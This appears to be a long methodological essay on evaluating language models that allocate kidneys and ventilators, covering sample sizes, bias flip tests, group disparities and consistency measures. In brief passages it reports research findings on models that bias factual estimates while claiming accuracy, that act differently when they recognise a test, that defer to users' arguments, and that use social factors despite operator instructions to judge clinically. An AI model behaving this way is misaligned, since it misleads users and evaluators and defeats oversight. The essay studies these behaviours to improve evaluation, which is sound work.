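Case writers can look for these patterns by comparing a person with one dependent to a person with two, as well as none to one. They can also test the same two-year gap in waiting time at both short and long waits, and repeat some pairs.

### Choosing the form of the answer

| Form | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one | Who comes first when someone must decide | Whether the choice was close |
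| Rank all | The order of a whole list, including the middle | The size of the gaps between patients |
| Rate each | Strength of preference, and ties | What the respondent would do with one kidney and two equal ratings |
| Allow a coin toss | Unwillingness to prefer either patient | The reason for it |
| Ask openly | Reasons, missing facts and unlisted considerations | Totals that are easy to compare |

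Forced choices show how many people prefer a patient, but not how strongly they prefer that patient. Freedman and colleagues put their 28 pairs of patient profiles to 289 people and gave each profile a score, *p*, so that the chance of respondents choosing profile *i* over profile *j* is *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). The top profile scored 1 and the next 0.236, which implies that about 81% of people would choose the first. They caution that these scores don't make saving the first patient more than four times as important as saving the second. In a simulated kidney exchange that used the scores only to break ties, almost the same patients received kidneys when the researchers kept the order of the profiles but spaced the scores evenly, so the order was enough for breaking ties.

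Ranking is efficient, since one ranking of fifteen patients implies 105 pairwise comparisons. But a ranking can't show circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which separate pairwise choices might reveal. Rankings and separate choices can also give different pictures of how a system treats groups. *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found this for one model's treatment of Black patients.

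Ratings are hard to compare between respondents, because one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 9. A coin-toss option is ambiguous, because some people choose it when they can't decide and others because they think a lottery is the fairest rule. Dickerson and colleagues also tried more specific options, including "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information".

Adding a neutral option can change the results greatly. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then in concrete dilemmas unrelated to allocation. When the abstract questions allowed "equal preference" or "depends" as answers, the models chose one of these between 48% and 100% of the time. Leaving out those neutral answers made the stated rankings match forced choices in the dilemmas much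 more closely. For one large model, the rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because so few decisive answers remained. An evaluator can learn from both forms by offering the neutral option first and then asking which patient the respondent would choose if they had to.

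Keswani and colleagues suggest another form, in which respondents fill in the number that would make two patients equal. Asking how long B must have waited to match A would give *k* directly. Research on economic choices has found that such answers can be inconsistent with the choices people make between complete options, so this form works better as a check than as a replacement.

### How many answers are enough

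The 12-to-8 vote in Keswani's interviews is a 60/40 split, but it is weak evidence of a majority. If the public were evenly divided, a sample of twenty would come out at least that lopsided about half the time. With *n* respondents, an evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm should declare a majority only when its share exceeds 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√*n*. For 100 respondents the cutoff is 59.8%, so if the true share is 60%, nearly half of all samples would miss it. To detect a true 60/40 split 80% of the time, the evaluator needs

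*n* = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

By the same calculation, detecting a 70/30 split requires 47 respondents, and detecting a 55/45 split requires about 780. Testing many pairs produces more false positives. If people were evenly divided on all 28 of Freedman's pairs, the 5% rule would still produce 1.4 apparent majorities on average.

A language model can produce 194 answers to a prompt in minutes, but they only measure how often that model picks A for that prompt. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that fresh runs may be independent draws from a model's possible outputs, but they are not independent in the way that different people's answers are. Treating the runs as separate participants is an error that Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls pseudoreplication.

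The same problem arises when an evaluator pools runs from several cases to describe a model's general tendency. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of answers per case and *ρ* measures how alike those answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose an evaluator runs 10 cases 20 times each and *ρ* is 0.8. The design effect is 1 + 0.8 × 19 = 16.2, so the 200 answers carry about as much information as 12 independent ones. Even unlimited reruns would raise that number only to 12.5, so the evaluator should write more cases.

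Earlier answers in a conversation can also affect later ones, so *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends recording where each conversation begins and ends. Dickerson and colleagues put their fourteen pairs to each model 60 times and kept the earlier answers in the conversation, as the human participants would have remembered theirs.

### Invented patients and real records

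Short invented cases, or vignettes, make it easy to isolate one attribute, but they omit many of the factors that decide a real allocation. Murray and colleagues instead gave models records from OPTN's kidney waiting list.

| | Typical vignette | Records as Murray and colleagues used them |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | Assumed | Blood group, tissue type, height and weight |
| Logistics | Absent | Home state, but no transport times |
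| Law and policy | Absent | Some inputs to the rules, such as listing date and EPTS score, but not the rules |
| Time pressure | Absent | Absent |
| Dependents, drinking, past crimes | Included if the evaluator wants them | Absent |

The researchers also left out some medical facts, such as previous transplants, to keep the prompts short enough for the models. Real patients differ in many fields at once, so a single choice between two records doesn't show which difference mattered. One compromise is to take a real record and change a single field. Testing decisions under time pressure requires a different method, such as a live simulation, because people can read a written record at leisure.

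The writer of a vignette also picks out the relevant facts, so the vignette doesn't test whether the system can find them. A system that gives sensible weight to a patient's dependents in a three-line vignette may overlook them when they appear on page 40 of the patient's file. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. Sixty-six used fixed cases, only 14 used real-world cases, and three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

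### Familiar cases and recognised tests

Snoswell and colleagues warn that newer models may have been trained on published test cases, though they don't measure the effect. Freedman's profiles have been public for years, along with the percentage of people who favoured each. A model trained on them could agree more often with the published majority without handling new patients any differently. To check for this, an evaluator can write new pairs with the same structure but different ages, illnesses and numbers, and see whether agreement falls.

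A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, even one it has never seen. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for factual estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good cause, often while the models insisted on accuracy in their written reasoning. Telling models they were being evaluated greatly reduced the bias, although most showed little clear awareness of a test when not told.

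Blandfort and colleagues saw signs of test awareness in some models' reasoning about triage, and they are cautious about what their results imply for real use. An evaluator can measure how much this affects the answers by presenting the same two patients once as a bare puzzle and once in a routine hospital request with ordinary patient notes. If the answers differ, those given to the hospital request are the better guide to what the system will do on a ward.

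## Ruling out choices that no defensible view supports

People who disagree about whether A or B should get the kidney would still agree that nobody should choose by surname, or give the organ to someone whose body will reject it within hours. Such choices are wrong on every view that anyone seriously defends, so an evaluator can count them as errors without settling what *k* should be. The evaluator first checks pairs in which one patient has the better claim in every respect, then pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as ethnicity. Theevaluator then checks how whole groups are treated over many decisions, where it is hardest to say that anything has gone wrong.

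### Pairs with only one defensible answer

Suppose A had waited six years, the same as B, and nothing else changed. Under the earlier formula A scores 15 + 6*k* and B scores 5 + 6*k*, so A comes first whatever credit the committee gives for waiting. A dominates B. Longer lists of considerations work the same way. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the strengths of the two claims on consideration *i*, and *w*ᵢ is its weight, A leads by

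Σ *w*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)

When A dominates B and every weight is positive, no term is negative and at least one is positive, so no choice of positive weights can put B ahead. A system that picks B has misread the case, answered partly at random or used a consideration that isn't on the list.

Because of that last possibility, the evaluator has to settle the list of considerations first. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) describes two patients who would each gain about 20 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health) if a treatment worked. The treatment had an 85% chance of working for A, and either an 82.5% or a 78.75% chance for B, so A's expected gain was larger by 0.5 or 1.25 quality-adjusted years. The models were told to focus on clinical considerations, such as success rates and expected outcomes, and A dominates B on that list.

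Each model first divided a probability of 1 between two patients, A and B. The researchers then asked again, adding one sentence that contrasted the patients socially, for instance by income. They tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5, with 20 runs for each combination of conditions. All four moved towards B when B was a caregiver, a parent or from a lower-income background, and they tended to move towards A when B was the older adult. Sex made no meaningful difference. GPT-5-mini was the most likely to switch to B outright, and it did so in nearly every run when the sentence used loaded words such as "privileged" and "disadvantaged". An irrelevant sentence about case numbers had no detectable effect, so the models were responding to what the social information meant.

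Whether this is an error depends on which considerations are on the list. Someone who thinks caregivers deserve priority would deny that B is weaker on every consideration, and might treat half a year of expected benefit as a tie. The models' behaviour fits that reading, since they moved less when A's lead was 1.25 years, and not meaningfully in further trials with a lead of 5. But the operator had told them to use clinical factors, and they used others. A dominance test is cleaner if the evaluator states the list in the question and makes the gaps wide.

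Three of the four models usually moved towards B only when the researchers let them see their own first answer. A hospital that updates patient notes during a conversation should also test its system with updates made during a conversation.

A hospital that has announced a lottery can fairly defend giving the kidney to the weaker patient, because drawing lots does so half the time. That defence doesn't work for a system that is supposed to weigh prognosis.

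Passing a few dominance pairs is weak evidence that a system rarely gets them wrong. Freedman's set has ten that hold age constant, and a system that got 26% of such pairs wrong would still have about a 5% chance of passing all ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). People don't answer even these pairs unanimously, so an evaluator should read the case behind a single failure before concluding that the system is faulty.

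### Changing one irrelevant attribute

The next test keeps every medical fact the same and changes only a detail that should not affect the decision. The flip rate is the share of pairs of cases in which the answer changes.

Official rules differ on which attributes should not affect an allocation. Britain's Equality Act protects age as well as race and sex, yet many allocation rules use age. The current liver score, MELD 3.0, gives women 1.33 extra points, which *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* criticises as lacking biological justification. A system that follows the score correctly would therefore fail a test that requires the same decision when only the patient's sex changes. Until October 2024, OPTN's scoring rated a kidney as lower quality if the donor was Black, according to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (2026).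 Disability is even harder to settle because it can affect prognosis, and advocates filed complaints about how US ventilator plans treated it. The evaluator should list the attributes excluded for the specific decision before running any tests.

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest tests of this kind on language models. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different social descriptions, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other patients. Patients described as having a high income got more advanced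 scans. Because more care is not always better care, a count of how often answers change between versions should also report which patients gained and which lost.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on 352 real visits to a children's emergency department. The models assigned each visit a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The researchers then added one line about the child's race, language, insurance, housing or a similar fact, although the prompt told the models to judge by clinical condition alone. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 16.02% of these variants, and in 5.27% after the researchers trained it further on triage cases. Larger models and models built for medicine were not consistently more stable.

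Some of the added lines, such as a hospital stay in the past 30 days for a related complaint, could be medically relevant, so not every changed answer is bias. A low flip rate is also not enough on its own, because a system that put every child at level 3 would never change its answer.

### Separating bias from noise

A model can also change its answer for no reason. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) took 9,346 patient descriptions from the records of a Boston emergency department and made a copy of each with the opposite sex and a first name to match. Five models assigned urgency levels to both versions. The researchers then repeated the test with name, age and sex removed.

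| Model | Flips after changing sex and name | Flips with name, age and sex removed | Flips against women for each flip against men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

The last column covers the test with sex and name changed. A flip counts against women when the female version gets the less urgent level.

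Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute flip rates of up to 5% to chance, and they conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender. The second column of figures casts doubt on that. With name, age and sex removed, the two twins should be the same text, so most of the remaining flips are inconsistent answers to the same text. This is a rough measure of noise, because a case without an age may be harder to judge. Changing sex and name clearly affects Gemini's decisions, but the flip rate alone doesn't show an effect beyond noise for DeepSeek, Mistral or Nemotron.

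The direction of the flips is more informative, because random flips should hurt men and women equally often. If *f* is the flip rate and *R* is the ratio in the last column, the net share of pairs in which the woman loses out is

*f* × (*R* − 1)/(*R* + 1)

This is about 4.4% for DeepSeek (12.0% × 1.15/3.15), or about 410 of the 9,346 pairs, and about 1.7% for Gemini. DeepSeek's imbalance was greatest for chest pain, where 91 flips went against women and 10 against men. Human clinicians have long made the same mistake with heart attacks.

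Telling DeepSeek to ignore demographics hardly changed its ratio, which was still 2.12. Removing name, age and sex brought the ratio to 1.00 but also reduced the model's agreement with the hospital's triage levels, perhaps because age is medically useful.

*Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas* (Xu, Zhu and Yan, 2026) tested nine models on choices with no relevant basis for preferring anyone, such as which of three people to take into a boat with one free place. The people differed only in attributes such as race, gender, age or disability. Across 50,400 trials, every model showed preferences. Open models leaned more towards marginalised groups, while closed models tended to favour mainstream ones. The most defensible answer to many of these questions is to draw lots, but the researchers asked the models to name one person. The results show how models break ties, and Gibson's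 trials suggest that these preferences can fade when patients differ enough medically.

### Comparing groups on a waiting list

A swap test compares one pair of cases at a time. A system can also treat groups differently through facts that look neutral, such as where patients live, and an evaluator can detect this only by looking at many decisions together. The two checks can give different results. DeepSeek showed bias in the swap test, but when Young and Matthews compared men and women it had placed at the same urgency level, hospital admission rates differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

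Murray and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, compared groups on kidney waiting lists. They built 20 cases from OPTN records, each with one donor kidney and 15 candidates, and gave them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. They first tested whether the models could identify which candidates each kidney would suit. Even with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 48% of the suitable matches, Claude 31% and Gemini 29%.

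In one task the model then chose a single candidate, and in the other it ranked all 15. The researchers shuffled the candidates' order and repeated the questions, which produced 300 single choices per model, or 15 per kidney. They ran each task with the full records and again without the fields that determine medical compatibility.

They compared groups in the rankings using the Borda score, a method from voting theory. A candidate ranked *k* in a list of *m* gets *m* − *k* points. With 15 candidates, first place gets 14 points and last place gets none. A group that does neither well nor badly averages 7.

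The winning candidate's group can have the lower average score. Suppose a system ranks five candidates from groups X and Y in the order X, Y, Y, X, X, which earns them 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. A candidate from group X gets the kidney, but the group averages only (4 + 1 + 0)/3 ≈ 1.7 points, while group Y averages 2.5.

Claude's results with the full records show a similar reversal:

| Group | Share of candidates | Share of single choices | Average Borda score |
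|---|---|---|---|
| White | 41% | 40% | 6.30 |
| Black | 30% | 38% | 7.47 |
| Hispanic | 20% | 15% | 8.07 |
| Asian | 8% | 7% | 5.96 |

Claude disadvantaged Hispanic candidates most when it made single choices, but favoured them most when it ranked candidates. Averaging does not fully explain such reversals, because Murray and colleagues still found opposite trends when they compared single choices with only the top-ranked candidates, which means the models' favourites changed with the task. Rozado (2026) describes a similar shift in hiring, where models favoured women when choosing between two CVs but came closer to parity when assessing each CV alone.

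The scoring formula can also change the result. The researchers tried dividing each Borda score by log₂(*k* + 1), which gives the top three candidates 14, 8.2 and 6 points and so puts more weight on the top of the list. When the compatibility fields were removed, Hispanic candidates' scores sometimes moved in the opposite direction under this formula than under the plain Borda score. The middle ranks matter in practice because a declined organ passes down the list. An evaluator should use the form of answer that the hospital will use, and report the others beside it.

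These figures are weaker evidence than 300 independent choices would be. Claude chose Hispanic candidates 44 times, 16 fewer than their proportional share of 60. Each kidney accounts for 15 choices, so a different outcome for one kidney could close almost the whole gap. Murray and colleagues also conclude that all three models ranked women and Asian candidates higher when the compatibility fields were missing. Their table of averages supports this for Claude and GPT-4o but shows the opposite for Gemini, so the Gemini result is doubtful.

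### Race and the ventilator score

The best-documented group effect comes from the SOFA score. Crisis plans that use it to rank patients for ventilators assume that patients with equal scores have equal chances of survival. In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption on 111,885 intensive care stays by Black and white patients at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

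They applied three published priority systems, including one from Pennsylvania that gives first priority to patients with a SOFA score below 6. Similar shares of white and Black patients qualified (68.0% and 66.9%), but 3.8% of the white patients in that top group died in hospital, compared with 2.7% of the Black patients. SOFA had overstated the Black patients' risk. The kidney part of the score probably contributed, because it relies on creatinine, a waste product in the blood that tends to be higher in Black patients than in white patients whose kidneys work equally well.

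To estimate how this would have affected priority, the researchers raised the cutoff for Black patients until the odds of death among those admitted matched the odds for white patients, which took two points. In a shortage so severe that only the top group gets treatment, the original cutoff would have wrongly turned away Black patients in 2,601 stays, or 15.6% of all stays by Black patients. The figures for the New York and Maryland systems were 9.0% and 6.5%.

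The direction of this finding is more certain than its size. Miller and colleagues matched average risk across everyone admitted, but a group with many low-risk members has a low average even if its members near the cutoff are in as much danger as other patients near it. The Black patients were nearly eight years younger on average. A rule meant to save the most lives should compare patients near the cutoff, where the gap was smaller in relative terms. Among patients who scored 6 to 8, 10.9% of Black patients and 12.4% of white patients died.

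Later studies found a similar pattern. In *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems*, a study of 166,751 intensive care patients, SOFA and two other scores predicted too many deaths among Black and Hispanic patients. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* reports that Black patients at the Yale hospitals were more likely to score 6 or above. A second study of Covid-19 patients in the same hospital system, *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, also found higher scores among Black patients, but no significant difference in hospital deaths. Ranking by SOFA would have lowered Black patients' priority without a matching difference in survival.

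*SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* reports that only 33% of Covid-19 patients with a SOFA score of 6 or more died, although many pandemic guidelines used that cutoff to identify people unlikely to survive.

### Reserve systems

A corrected score would compare individuals more fairly, but a community with more severe illness would still need more ventilators. Miller and colleagues describe reserve systems as one response. Planners set aside part of the supply for a category of patients, such as people from disadvantaged postcodes, and staff rank patients only against others in the same category. Reserve systems have been used in organ donation and school voucher programmes.

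Suppose a hospital has ten ventilators and ranks its patients by expected survival. The patients ranked 4, 9, 11 and 12 come from disadvantaged areas, and the hospital reserves three ventilators for such patients. The result depends on when it fills the reserve:

| Method | Ranks treated | Patients from disadvantaged areas |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 1 to 10 | 2 |
| Reserve filled first | 1 to 9, and 11 | 3 |
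| Reserve filled last | 1 to 7, 9, 11 and 12 | 4 |

If staff fill the reserve last, patient 4 takes an ordinary ventilator and leaves a reserved one for someone else. A hospital that announces only "three reserved ventilators" has not specified the order in which staff fill them.

With either order, patient 10 loses to patient 11 despite better odds of survival. A dominance test based only on survival would count this as an error. The hospital has decided that where patients live is relevant, so the evaluator has to add it to the list of considerations.

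### When groups get different shares

A system should not fail just because it gives a group less than its proportional share, since people disagree about proportional shares as much as they do about waiting time. They can also dispute what the share should be proportional to, because a group's share of the population can differ from its share of the waiting list, and both can differ from its share of the patients a given kidney would suit.

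Suppose 200 patients, 100 from each of two groups, need 100 ventilators, and everyone without one will die. With a ventilator, 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second would survive. A perfect predictor would give the ventilators to those 100 people and save them all, but the groups would get unequal shares. An equal split would save 50 people in the first group and 40 in the second, so ten more people would die. Someone could still defend the equal split, for example if the second group's chances are worse because of years of poor medical care. Counting ventilators can't settle that argument, because it is about justice. An evaluator also can't require fairness on every measure at once. As Young and Matthews note, statisticians have proved that several common measures can't all be satisfied when outcomes differ between groups, except in special cases.

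A disparity is therefore a reason to look for its cause. To investigate why Claude chose a low share of Hispanic patients, an evaluator could start by changing only the ethnicity field in the same records. If the choices change more than they do when the unchanged records are rerun, the system is wrongly using ethnicity. If they don't, some other field is responsible, perhaps blood group or time on the list. The evaluator can then check whether that field is accurate and means the same thing for every group, which was not true of creatinine. If it passes, the remaining disagreement is about whether the field should affect priority, and more testing of the model won't resolve that.

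## Testing consistency

After ruling out the indefensible choices, an evaluator is left with cases where someone could reasonably argue for either patient. The evaluator can start by testing whether the system decides these cases consistently.

### Four tests and their scores

| Test | What the evaluator changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | Share of runs that give the most common answer |
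| Order | Which patient comes first | Share of pairs in which the chosen patient changes |
| Wording | The sentences, but not the facts | Share of rewordings that change the chosen patient |
| Ranking | Nothing, but the system judges every pair in a set | Number of contradictions among its choices |

Suppose a system answers the same two-option case 20 times and picks A 17 times. Its stability is 17/20, or 85%, and the lowest possible score is 50%. Some studies instead report how often two answers to the same case differ. If a system picks A with probability *p*, two answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 25.5% when *p* is 0.85. The same behaviour can therefore appear as a 15% reversal rate in one study and a 25.5% flip rate in another.

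Language models have a temperature setting that controls how random their answers are. Setting it to zero removes most of the variation, so an evaluator should use the setting that the hospital will use. Dickerson and colleagues tried temperatures of 0, 1 and 2 on their fourteen kidney pairs, and the models usually preferred the same patient at all three. But on the same two pairs, six of the nine models chose one patient at 0 and 2 and the other at 1. Temperature is unlikely to cause that pattern, but two swapped rows in the results would explain it.

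For the order test, the evaluator should report results for each order separately. Suppose a system picks A in 90% of runs when A comes first and in 30% when B comes first. Reporting only the 60% average would make this look like a mild preference for A and hide the 60-point effect of position.

Rewording is harder because it can change the facts. "Will gain 15 years" and "will die 15 years sooner without it" give the same number, but some readers will take the second as a claim about urgency. Someone who hasn't seen the system's answers should confirm that all the versions mean the same thing. Blandfort and colleagues tried ten versions of a sentence stating the user's preference in a triage task, using capitals, the passive voice, filler words and synonyms. An evaluator can vary patient descriptions in the same ways. For both order and wording, only flips beyond the number seen in the repeat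 test count as an effect of the change.

### Counting circular triads

If a system prefers patient A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking of the three fits all its preferences. Statisticians call this a circular triad. The order of comparisons then decides who gets the kidney. If staff compare A with B and then the winner with C, C gets it, but if they start with B and C and then compare the winner with A, A gets it.

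Eight patients form 56 groups of three, which is slow to check by hand. A formula that goes back to Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith needs only the number of comparisons that each patient wins. With *n* patients, and *a*ᵢ wins for patient *i*, the number of circular triads is

*d* = *n*(*n* − 1)(2*n* − 1)/12 − ½ Σ *a*ᵢ²

In the cycle above, each patient wins once, so *d* = (3 × 2 × 5)/12 − ½(1 + 1 + 1) = 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. If A instead beats both B and C, and B beats C, the wins are 2, 1 and 0, so *d* = 2.5 − ½(4 + 1 + 0) = 0.

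Eight profiles, as in Freedman's set, form 56 triads, of which at most 20 can be circular. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce 14 circular triads on average, because two of the eight ways to decide a triad's three pairs are circular. Kendall's coefficient of consistency converts the number of circular triads, *d*, into a score, which for eight profiles is 1 − *d*/20. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking. Coin tosses average 0.3, so a low positive score isn't evidence of any order. The University of Tübingen's software for the test includes an example from 1940 in which a dog chose between six foods in pairs. The dog's choices contained five circular triads out of a possible eight, the same number that random choices would produce on average, giving a coefficient of 0.375.

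Iida notes that the original test was for comparisons without ties, so an evaluator who allows a coin toss as an answer must follow it with a forced choice. The evaluator should also run each pair in both orders before counting cycles. A system that always picks the first patient listed will appear to have a perfect ranking if the pairs are A–B, A–C and B–C, but a cycle if they are A–B, B–C and C–A.

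### How consistent people are

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues measured how often people reverse themselves on kidney cases. They ran up to ten online sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs came back in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their attributes shuffled. The researchers meant three of these pairs to be clear and three to be controversial. This table shows how often people gave their own usual answer, as the range across the three pairs of each kind:

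| Experiment | Clear pairs | Controversial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First (19 people, four attributes) | 99.0–99.5% | 89.7–95.3% |
| Second (52 people, five attributes) | 99.0–99.6% | 85.8–87.9% |

In the second experiment, participants went against their usual choice about 1% of the time on clear pairs and 12 to 14% of the time on controversial ones. Only five of the 52 participants never reversed themselves. The first experiment found a smaller effect, possibly because only one of its three "controversial" pairs really divided participants.

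People reversed their choices more often when the two patients scored close together under each person's own weighting of the attributes, which the researchers estimated from their answers. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the reversals. In the second experiment, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice, and for one pair these took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. The amount of information alone doesn't explain the reversals either, because one of the clear pairs differed in all five attributes, as the controversial pairs did.

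In one controversial pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life and had waited 5 years, while patient B would gain 20 and had waited 3. They also differed in weight, dependents and ability to work. The answers split 53% to 47%, yet individuals gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. Most of the split therefore came from people disagreeing with one another rather than changing their minds.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs, compared with about 74% for models of different people. Some of this disagreement comes from the fitting itself, because 60 answers are too few to identify a rule exactly. When the researchers fitted models to answers generated from one fixed rule, the predictions matched for only about 88% of pairs,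 so for the same person only the gap between 88% and 80% needs another explanation.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found a similar range among 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair contained more trade-offs.

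For rankings, *Economic valuation by the method of paired comparison* (Peterson and Brown, 1998) found that people's choices between goods and sums of money generally supported the assumption that preferences form an order. None of these participants was allocating a real kidney, and most of Boerstler's were in the United States, so transplant doctors may be more or less consistent. The figures still give an evaluator a more realistic benchmark than 100% consistency. An evaluator could expect near-perfect stability on clear cases and tolerate some reversals on close ones.

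### How consistent language models are

Dickerson and colleagues reran their fourteen kidney pairs with three changes to the procedure. The table shows how many times a model's preferred patient changed, for five of the nine models:

| Model | Patients swapped | Pairs shuffled | Earlier answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 6 | 4 |
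| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Almost all the changes came in the seven pairs where the patients had different numbers of dependents. Swapping the patients never changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference, but shuffling the pairs changed it six times, so one test can't replace another. When the researchers gave the models Freedman's 28 pairs without the earlier answers, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whoever was called Patient A if the choice was between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same state of health.

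The order of options also affects newer models. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models give way to users, 82.7% of model-question pairs produced the same answer in all 33 runs, and listing an option first raised its share by only 2.1 percentage points on average. GPT-5-mini was an exception when asked follow-up questions. It favoured the option listed last by up to 23.3 points in a yes-or-no format, and the one listed first by up to 15.8 points in an open format. An order effect measured in one answer format may therefore reverse in another.

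Most evidence on how wording affects decisions comes from outside medicine. Van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 129,156 judgements of everyday dilemmas from four models. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial changes to the text but changed when the story was told from another point of view. Instability was concentrated in morally ambiguous cases, as it was for people. A change of narrator may carry information about who is asking and why, so not every changed verdict is an error. In a hospital, though, it would be hard to defend changing a patient's priority because a relative wrote the summary instead of the surgeon.

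In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, the most direct test of rankings, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was morally worse. The two wrongs broke different principles from a set of seven, such as loyalty or care for people's physical well-being, which gives 21 pairs. They built six versions of the 21 pairs, at different levels of severity, from short descriptions that earlier researchers had tested and rated. They presented each version in both orders, which gave 60 sets of answers across the five models. They switched off the models' reasoning and took the probability of each answer from the model's predictions for its first token (a word or piece of a word).

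In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers formed a single ranking. Only eight sets did so with at least 90% probability on every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the contradictions in it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and the second least bad in the other.

Wasson and colleagues describe the rankings as weak and unstable. The order effects support that, but the figure of 36 out of 60 reflects more consistency than it appears to. A set fails if even one of its 35 triads is circular, and coin tosses would produce a perfect ranking of seven items only about once in 400 sets. The models' answers had a good deal of structure, though much of it depended on the order of presentation.

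Averaging the answers hid this. After averaging, four of the five models had consistent, nearly identical rankings, but these matched none of the individual sets. For example, suppose a model prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.9 in either order of presentation. In one order it prefers C to A with probability 0.6, which makes a cycle, and in the other it prefers A to C with probability 0.9. On average it prefers A to C with probability (0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65, and the cycle disappears. An evaluator should count circular triads in each set before averaging.

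### When a changed answer is not a fault

Someone may change their answer because they have thought of something new, as four of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed did. A repeat test would score these people as unstable, though their later answers may be better. In the larger study of 404 people, some participants came to rely on fewer attributes over time, while others varied with no clear pattern. A choice between two patients doesn't show why an answer changed, so the evaluator has to ask for reasons and see whether the new view lasts.

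If a language model keeps no memory between runs, reflection on its earlier answer can't explain why it answers differently in a later one. Within one conversation, a model might change its answer because it heard a good argument or because it gave in to the user. To tell these apart, the evaluator can argue for one option in one conversation and make an equally good case for the other in a separate conversation. If the model ends up agreeing with whichever option the evaluator argued for, it is being led by the user.

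An attribute's weight may also properly depend on the rest of the case. Evaluators often change one attribute, see how the choice changes, and assume that the attribute has the same weight everywhere. In 1988 the philosopher Shelly Kagan called the assumption behind this the additive fallacy. It treats the moral status of a case as a sum of separate contributions, so a factor that makes a difference in one comparison must make the same difference in all others. For the two interviewees who counted dependents only if the children or the patient were young, a pair of older patients with adult dependents would suggest that dependents don't matter, and a pair of young parents would suggest that they do. Both results would be correct and consistent with each other. Answers to different questions needn't match either, since someone may hold a patient responsible for an illness and still refuse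 to rank patients by responsibility.

An operator can excuse any pattern of decisions after the fact by saying that a weight depends on context. Operators who make this claim should state the condition in advance so that the evaluator can write new pairs of cases to check it.

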